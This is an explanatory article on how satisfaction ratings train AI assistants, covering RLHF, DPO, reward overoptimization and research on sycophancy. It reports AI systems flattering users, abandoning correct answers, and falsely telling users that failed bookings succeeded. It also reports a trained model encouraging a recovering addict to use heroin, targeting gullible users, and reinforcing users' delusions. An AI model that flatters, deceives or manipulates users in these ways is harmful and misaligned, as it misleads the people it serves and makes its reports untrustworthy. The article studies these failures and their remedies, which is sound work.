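# Training AI assistants on feedback other than user satisfaction

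## What are satisfaction ratings, and how do they train an assistant?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting likely next words. Developers turn one into an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of this training, people pick the better of two answers or press a thumbs-up button under a single answer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they favoured. These judgements are satisfaction ratings, which measure how much a user or rater liked an answer during the conversation or just after it. A satisfaction rating is one kind of feedback signal, a term for any measurement of an interaction that a developer uses to train a model or to choose between models.

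Satisfaction ratings are quick to give, and they work for requests that have no answer key. But people can like an answer that is wrong, or one that only repeats what they already thought. So researchers have looked at other signals: what users do, whether an answer was new to them, whether they learned from it, and how they judge advice once they know its results. Most of these signals would go through the same training process as satisfaction ratings do now.

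### From a rating to a reward

In an invented example, a user has spent a year planning a business that sells houseplants by monthly subscription. The user is about to leave a job to start it and asks an assistant for comments on the plan. Each $30 box costs $26 to fill and post, which leaves $4. The user expects subscribers to stay ten months, so each one would bring in $40. On another page, the user budgets $6,000 for advertising to win the first 100 subscribers, or $60 each. The plan doesn't compare the two figures, which show that the business would lose $20 on every new subscriber.

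The assistant drafts two replies. In the warm reply, it praises the idea and the user's persistence, polishes the wording, and names two plant fairs where the user could find customers. In the critical reply, it points out the $20 loss and suggests selling fifty boxes at a local market before resigning.

Developers now combine several kinds of training, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They show the model good answers to imitate, reward it for passing automatic checks in areas like mathematics, and use preferences for qualities that are hard to specify. They rely mostly on preferences to train a model to comment on a business plan, because no automatic check can settle which reply is better.

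The standard way to train an assistant on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting people's judgements. Finally, they trained the assistant to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

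To get from choices to scores, reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the warm answer has score *w* and the critical answer has score *c*, then

P(a rater prefers the warm answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* − *c*))

Suppose the warm answer scores 1.5 and the critical one scores 0.5. For this gap of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick the warm answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the critical one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over thousands of pairs.

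The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. A comparison therefore shows which answer a rater liked more, but not whether either was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the data is often just the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, so developers must handle it differently. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from single answers labeled positive or negative. Scores from 1 to 5 are easier to convert into comparisons, since a developer can pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

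In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. They measure drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities to every answer, and a setting called β controls how heavily it counts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates a known result that, if training reaches its optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(score/β).

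The plant example shows how this can suppress a minority opinion. If the starting model wrote only these two replies, each half the time, then with β at 1 the trained model would write the warm one 73% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.25, the odds become e⁴ to 1 and the model would write the warm reply 98% of the time, so users would almost never see the critical reply that a quarter of the raters preferred.

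Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Since scores determine the best probabilities, Rafailov and colleagues worked backward from the model's probabilities to the scores they imply. They put those scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the assistant directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a bigger step when the model's implied ranking is badly wrong. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. DPO is simpler to run, but like RLHF, it learns whatever preferences the raters had.

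### Who rates, and what the ratings decide

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the author of each prompt wanted, but acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the prompt could get this wrong. The contractors disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons.

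A paid rater who reads the plant plan doesn't know what its author already understands about advertising and won't find out how the business went. But the rater also has no pride invested in the plan. Lambert asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers, or whether separating the two jobs would avoid sycophancy, a question he traces to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. Separate raters couldn't provide the signals that later sections examine, because only the user can report that an answer was new or take a test that shows whether they learned.

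End users rate answers too, through thumbs buttons and occasional side-by-side choices. Companies use these ratings both to train models and to evaluate them, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a candidate model and the company compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the current model.

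Training on ratings changes a model's parameters, while an A/B test only informs the decision to release it. But a company that repeatedly releases whichever candidate users like best is selecting for user approval, even if no user's rating enters training. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the reward would not end this selection.

### Why a good proxy can go bad

Developers want answers that are correct and useful, but those qualities are hard to measure, so they measure how much people like the answers as a proxy. This proxy has worked well. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

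Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

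The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the drift setting above). The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and optimizing past that point lowers the gold score.

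More data delays the harm, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. They advise letting the model drift from its starting point in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, because further drift risks over-optimizing.

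Both experiments measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates, and treated the judge as right by definition. When the judges are human, there is also a gap between what raters prefer and what users need. Neither collecting more ratings of the same kind nor testing with the same raters reduces it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them.

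If raters' mistakes are random, some of the optimization is wasted on noise. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case with normally distributed quantities. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of the apparent gain is real, so true quality still rises. Consistent bias is more dangerous because it pushes every update in the same direction. If raters tend to prefer praise, the model can raise its score by praising more, whether or not the praise is deserved.

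### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or endorsing a user when the evidence does not justify it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes it more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. To test for it, the researchers asked assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and then asked again with a line such as "I wrote the poem" added. The text was the same both times, so its quality could not explain any extra praise.

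*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test. An answer is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less honest or rigorous, for example by leaving a bad premise unexamined. The warm answer to the plant seller meets all three conditions, since the assistant responds to an obvious hope with praise and leaves out the $20 loss. The same praise would have been accurate, and so not sycophantic, if the numbers had added up. The critical answer responds to the same hope and could be just as friendly, but it states the loss instead of shifting towards that hope, so it is not sycophantic.

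Under this definition, an answer can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. The plant fairs may exist, and the user may well be persistent. A fact-checker would pass the warm answer, and so might a hurried rater who never multiplied $4 by ten. Li and colleagues' rule explains why tone is a poor guide, but they have tried it on only 48 examples, so it is still unclear how reliably people can apply it.

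In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" (quoted in the paper *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). A rating given seconds after an answer can only record whether the user is happy in the short term.

### Four choices behind any feedback signal

The moment of asking is one of four things that a developer settles, deliberately or not, in designing a feedback signal:

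- What to ask or observe. The question can be whether the user liked the answer, or whether it contained anything new. The developer can also skip questions and watch behaviour, such as whether the user asked for another answer or closed the tab.
- When to do it: during the conversation, just after it, or weeks later when the advice has had results.
- Whose judgement or behaviour to use. The candidates include the user, a paid rater, an expert, and a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user's part.
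- How the measurement becomes a reward. It can produce pairs for a reward model or for DPO, or a score for each answer, or it can serve only in A/B tests. It also needs a weight, because companies mix signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers.

Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict on the plant plan. For example, the user might already have had doubts about advertising costs but never have heard of the two plant fairs.

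| Signal | What the developer asks or measures | When | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | Which answer did you like more? | At once | Warm: it is pleasant to read and supports the decision to resign |
| Perceived novelty | Which answer contained something you had not considered? | At once | Warm: the fairs are news, the doubt about costs is not |
| Tested learning | Can the user work out, without the assistant, whether a plan with different figures makes money? | Before and after the conversation | Critical: it demonstrates the calculation |
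| Hindsight feedback (a judgement made once results are known) | Which answer was better advice? | Months later | Critical, if the business loses money as the figures predict |

Developers can use any of these verdicts to choose the "preferred" answer in the Bradley-Terry formula without changing the rest of the training. Rewarding the first two would make the warm answer more common, while rewarding the last two would favor the critical one.

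None of these verdicts is certain, though. If the user had never thought about advertising costs, the critical answer would also win on novelty. A user who crams the method for the test may forget it before making another plan. Results depend on luck, since one popular video could sell out the first thousand boxes and make the warm answer look wise. If the user follows the critical answer, tries the market stall and keeps the job, the subscription business never opens, so nobody observes the loss that the advice prevented. To reward that answer for its results, a developer would have to estimate what would have happened if the business had opened.

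## Does training on satisfaction make assistants flatter users?

Training on satisfaction ratings would make an assistant more sycophantic if people rate flattery highly and the model learns to produce more of it. Researchers have good evidence that people do, at least when they ask for personal advice. Simulations also show that a model can learn to flatter and deceive users when their ratings are its only reward, and OpenAI thinks such ratings contributed to sycophancy in a 2025 release of ChatGPT. But two studies from late 2026 found that open models were already sycophantic before any training on preferences. Ratings are therefore one cause among several, and replacing them would probably remove only part of the flattery.

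### Measures of sycophancy

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways. They checked whether the assistants praised a poem more when the user claimed to have written it. They also challenged correct answers, suggested wrong ones, and credited famous poems to the wrong poet. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Hesitantly suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. Other researchers have tested opinions and personal advice, which have no answer key.

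| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Claims to have written, or to like, a text | The assistant praises it more than the same text without the remark |
| Pushback | Objects to a correct answer | The assistant drops the correct answer |
| Suggested answer | Offers a wrong answer along with the question | The assistant becomes less accurate |
| Mimicry | Credits a poem to the wrong poet | The assistant repeats the error, though it can name the right poet when asked |
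| Opinion | Describes their own views, then asks which of two positions is right | The assistant picks the user's side more than half the time |
| Social | Asks for advice or describes a conflict | The assistant validates the user, avoids giving guidance or accepts a doubtful premise |

An assistant can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The opinion test also counts every match with the user's view, even when the user has the better argument.

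### Do people rate flattery higher?

The strongest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in the dilemma of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to endorse or to disapprove of their behaviour.

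Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9% more in the live chat and one of the imagined dilemmas, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. After the live chat, people who had talked to the endorsing model judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. A developer who trained on these participants' ratings would have rewarded the replies that made them less willing to make amends.

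The researchers varied the replies and compared separate groups, so the results are causal evidence that endorsement raises ratings. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from enjoying endorsement and how much from disliking criticism, because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The researchers left it out because they found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. All the participants were in the United States and gave their ratings after a single conversation.

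Thumbs ratings from ordinary use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, adopts the assistant's value judgments, or acts against their own values. The most common severe form, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

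This is a correlation. The researchers had no data on how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who hand their decisions to an assistant may simply rate more generously. Thumbs-up ratings were far less common than average in conversations where users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. They remained more common than average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm users have noticed but miss false beliefs, because users who hold them have no reason to complain.

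Developers also train on comparisons between answers, where the preference for agreement is smaller. In their 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

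Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%. The analysis controls for the other labeled features, but raters may have responded to qualities that none of the 23 features captured.

It also leaves open whether raters were rewarding flattery or just agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, across three sets of human preferences, including the Anthropic data. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less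 agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples raters from five countries to study differences in values.

These gaps were often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and was −2.3 in Community Alignment. The three projects differed in their raters, questions and the judgment they asked for, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. It does suggest that human feedback doesn't always favor flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on data full of correct agreement could still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

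Raters can also reward sycophancy because they don't know the facts. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed the error with answers that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access and were not the users being corrected, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

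### From raters' preferences to a model's behaviour

A preference for agreement in the data does not guarantee a more sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which it produces one. Take a question that contains a false belief, and let *p* be the starting model's chance of agreeing with it. Let *A* be the average of RLHF's multiplier, e^(score/β), over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *C* its average over the answers that correct the user. Then

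change in the chance of agreeing = *p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when *A* is larger than *C*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so it has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

Because the averages are of multipliers rather than scores, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and scores 4. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.4. With β at 10, which keeps the model close to its starting point, agreement falls from 50% to 49%. With β at 1, it rises to 70%, because the charming answer's multiplier is now 55 times that of the other agreeing answers. The same reward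 model can therefore reduce sycophancy under light training and increase it under heavy training. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that favoured agreement with false beliefs, and the size of that bias predicted the direction in which the trained model's behaviour changed.

Tests on Anthropic's reward models gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues had an early version of Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' misattributions. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

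The 2026 disempowerment study ran a similar test with a newer reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, using this model to pick the best of up to 32 answers neither raised nor lowered the share of such replies by much. The reward model did not reproduce the bias in the raw thumbs ratings.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

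Those reward models combined several aims, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user feedback is the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Simulated users talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations as positive and the worst-rated as negative, trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and repeated the process with the updated model.

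They built four settings in which an honest answer could cost the model approval:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful urges such as drug use or violence.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error message.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something risky and would feel good afterwards if they did it.
- In political chats, users revealed their opinions through their questions.

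Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In one therapy chat, a chef recovering from heroin addiction was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model called taking "a small hit" a great idea. In the booking tasks, the model told users that failed reservations had gone through. It also learned to leave out the dangers of risky actions, which made users more likely to take those actions.

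In another test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model received notes on each user's history and character that described some users as gullible and others as independent. It learned to give harmful replies to the gullible users and appropriate ones to everyone else. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the model could identify them from subtle differences in users' first messages, although this was sometimes harder.

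Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% exploitable users, the model's scores on two of the sycophancy measures from 2023 were no different from before. A company that looked only at average scores would have missed the harm, because it fell on one user in fifty.

Two remedies the researchers tried also worked poorly. They mixed in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, which barely reduced the harm in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking tasks, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it warned one film fan that subtitles can be tiring.

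This is causal evidence, since the researchers compared the same model before and after training on known feedback. But they wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training does when such users exist and no other reward counteracts their ratings. It doesn't show how many real users would approve of such replies, or how far a company's other rewards would counteract that approval.

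### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally ran something closer to a real-world test when it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

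In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, from May 2, it blamed a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including the extra reward from thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

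An invented calculation with the plant seller's two replies shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the critical reply scores one point higher on the primary reward, and the warm reply scores two points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of one quarter, the critical reply wins by half a point. If the weight is three quarters, the warm reply wins by half a point, even though the primary reward has not changed.

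OpenAI also had a chance to stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

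It then promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release checks and treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction;
- let users choose among several default personalities.

Long-term satisfaction is still satisfaction, so that particular promise would change the timing of the question more than the question itself.

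The episode is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that removes only the thumbs reward. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The evidence about A/B tests is more direct. OpenAI compared two models and released the more sycophantic one largely because users seemed to like it.

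### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy is common beyond that one release. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. But a survey of finished models can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour. Researchers need copies of a model saved after each stage to find that out, and most companies don't release them.

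In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models for which such copies exist. They tested each model first as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, then after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then after training on preferences. The scores below are the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

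| Test | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the social test, the largest increases came earlier, by the time the models had learned to imitate example answers. OLMo 3 is a partial exception, since preference training raised its score on all three tests. Its largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from training that rewards answers a program can check.

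Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. Examples for imitation and examples for preference training activated it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples. Even so, in all three families the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training pushed the models further towards sycophancy.

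These results don't rule out satisfaction ratings as a cause of flattery. Larger AI models wrote many of the example answers, and their developers had trained them on preferences. If those older ratings favored flattery, a new model could have learned it by imitating the answers, and the study had no way to trace this. The models studied are also small, and their preference training differs from a company rewarding a model based on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

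*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy starts. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved models from five families and measured each model's lead, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely its own answer was than the user's wrong suggestion. A remark such as "I think the answer is B" reduces the lead, and the model changes its answer only if the reduction is larger than the lead. If the remark reduces the lead by 2, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 5 keeps it. Training after the base stage made models' leads roughly two to twenty times larger. An assistant can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while still giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

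Base models already deferred to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's, but they mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, including answers it had held firmly. This tendency began with supervised fine-tuning in the two families with a saved copy from that stage. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so the effect of preference training depends on the developer's data and method.

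Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some rubrics rewarded agreement outright. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model, each to satisfy one of the rubrics or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites, and the original rubric produced more of it for all 20 values. The comparison is causal, but the researchers had picked values they expected to cause problems. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

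Assistants can also become more agreeable without further training. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question, much as an assistant with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. OpenAI also reported that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse in GPT-4o, although it had no evidence of a general effect. A developer who adopts a better feedback signal would still need to test the assistant with users' profiles included.

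## How do users and assistants come to confirm each other's beliefs?

Flattery can do lasting harm when the user counts it as evidence. In a confirmation loop, an assistant returns a user's belief and the user takes this as further support for it. This can happen in three ways:

- Within a conversation, the assistant echoes a view and the user grows surer of it.
- Across training rounds, users approve of the echoes, and the developer trains the next model to produce more of them.
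- Across a population, one assistant learns from many people and passes their views back to them, so their views converge.

The evidence is strongest for the first loop, while support for the second comes from artificial training experiments and support for the third is mostly theoretical. Contradicting users does not reliably break the first loop, because they learn as little from an assistant that always objects as from one that always agrees.

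### Echoes within a conversation

Suppose the plant seller is 60% sure that the business will make money and says so, and the assistant agrees. The seller assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The seller's odds start at 1.5 to 1 (60% to 40%), and under Bayes' rule the seller should multiply them by this ratio.

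| Echoes so far | Odds that the business will make money | Seller's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% |

If the assistant would have agreed whether or not the business was sound, the true ratio is 1 and the seller should still be 60% sure. The seller multiplied correctly but used the wrong ratio. Even if the first agreement was informative, the second and third would add little, because the same model was judging the same plan.

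Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the assistant is impartial. Each user starts undecided about whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The surer the user is of one side, the more often they voice it. The assistant then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. The user treats both kinds of reply as impartial, so each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Twelve replies in a row on the same side take a user from 50% confidence in that side to more than 99%.

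The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial assistant. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic carry no information, so users become convinced of whichever view they happened to voice first. An assistant that made up facts at random misled fewer users, because its errors did not depend on their opinions.

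Two remedies helped, but neither was enough. An assistant that could report only true facts still misled some users by choosing facts that suited their beliefs. When users knew that the assistant might be sycophantic, far fewer became sure of the false answer, and a very sycophantic assistant was the easiest to detect. Even with both remedies, false certainty became more common as sycophancy increased, probably because carefully chosen facts look less suspicious than invented ones. Rewarding only factual accuracy would therefore reduce this mutual confirmation but not eliminate it.

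These simulated users learned about the world only through the assistant, whereas a real plant seller also sees sales figures and talks to friends. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a model in which a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. In a model like this, outside evidence can move a user out of the delusional state only if it is strong enough.

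Real conversations suggest that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studies 390,447 messages from chat logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages that endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the data significantly better than one in which chatbots only echo their users. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

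The strongest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, endorsing a delusion roughly tripled the odds that it would do so again, and raised the odds that the user would by about half. A developer who scores each answer separately could miss this, so a new signal should also reward an assistant for taking back something it was wrong to endorse.

This evidence comes from people who suffered unusually severe episodes, and the labels were often wrong. The researchers also could not experiment, because it would be unethical to provoke delusions. They showed that chatbots' messages help predict what users write next, but something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could have contributed to both.

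### Would it help if assistants disagreed?

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved that if an assistant picks examples to fit each user's current guess, and users take them for a fair sample, then a group of rational users gets no closer to the truth on average, though each user becomes surer of their own guess. Batista and Griffiths then tested something close to an obvious remedy, an assistant that challenges its users.

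They then gave 557 people a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, an assistant running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming assistant might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another assistant took random even numbers from a fixed list, and a default version had no special instructions for choosing examples.

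| Assistant | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

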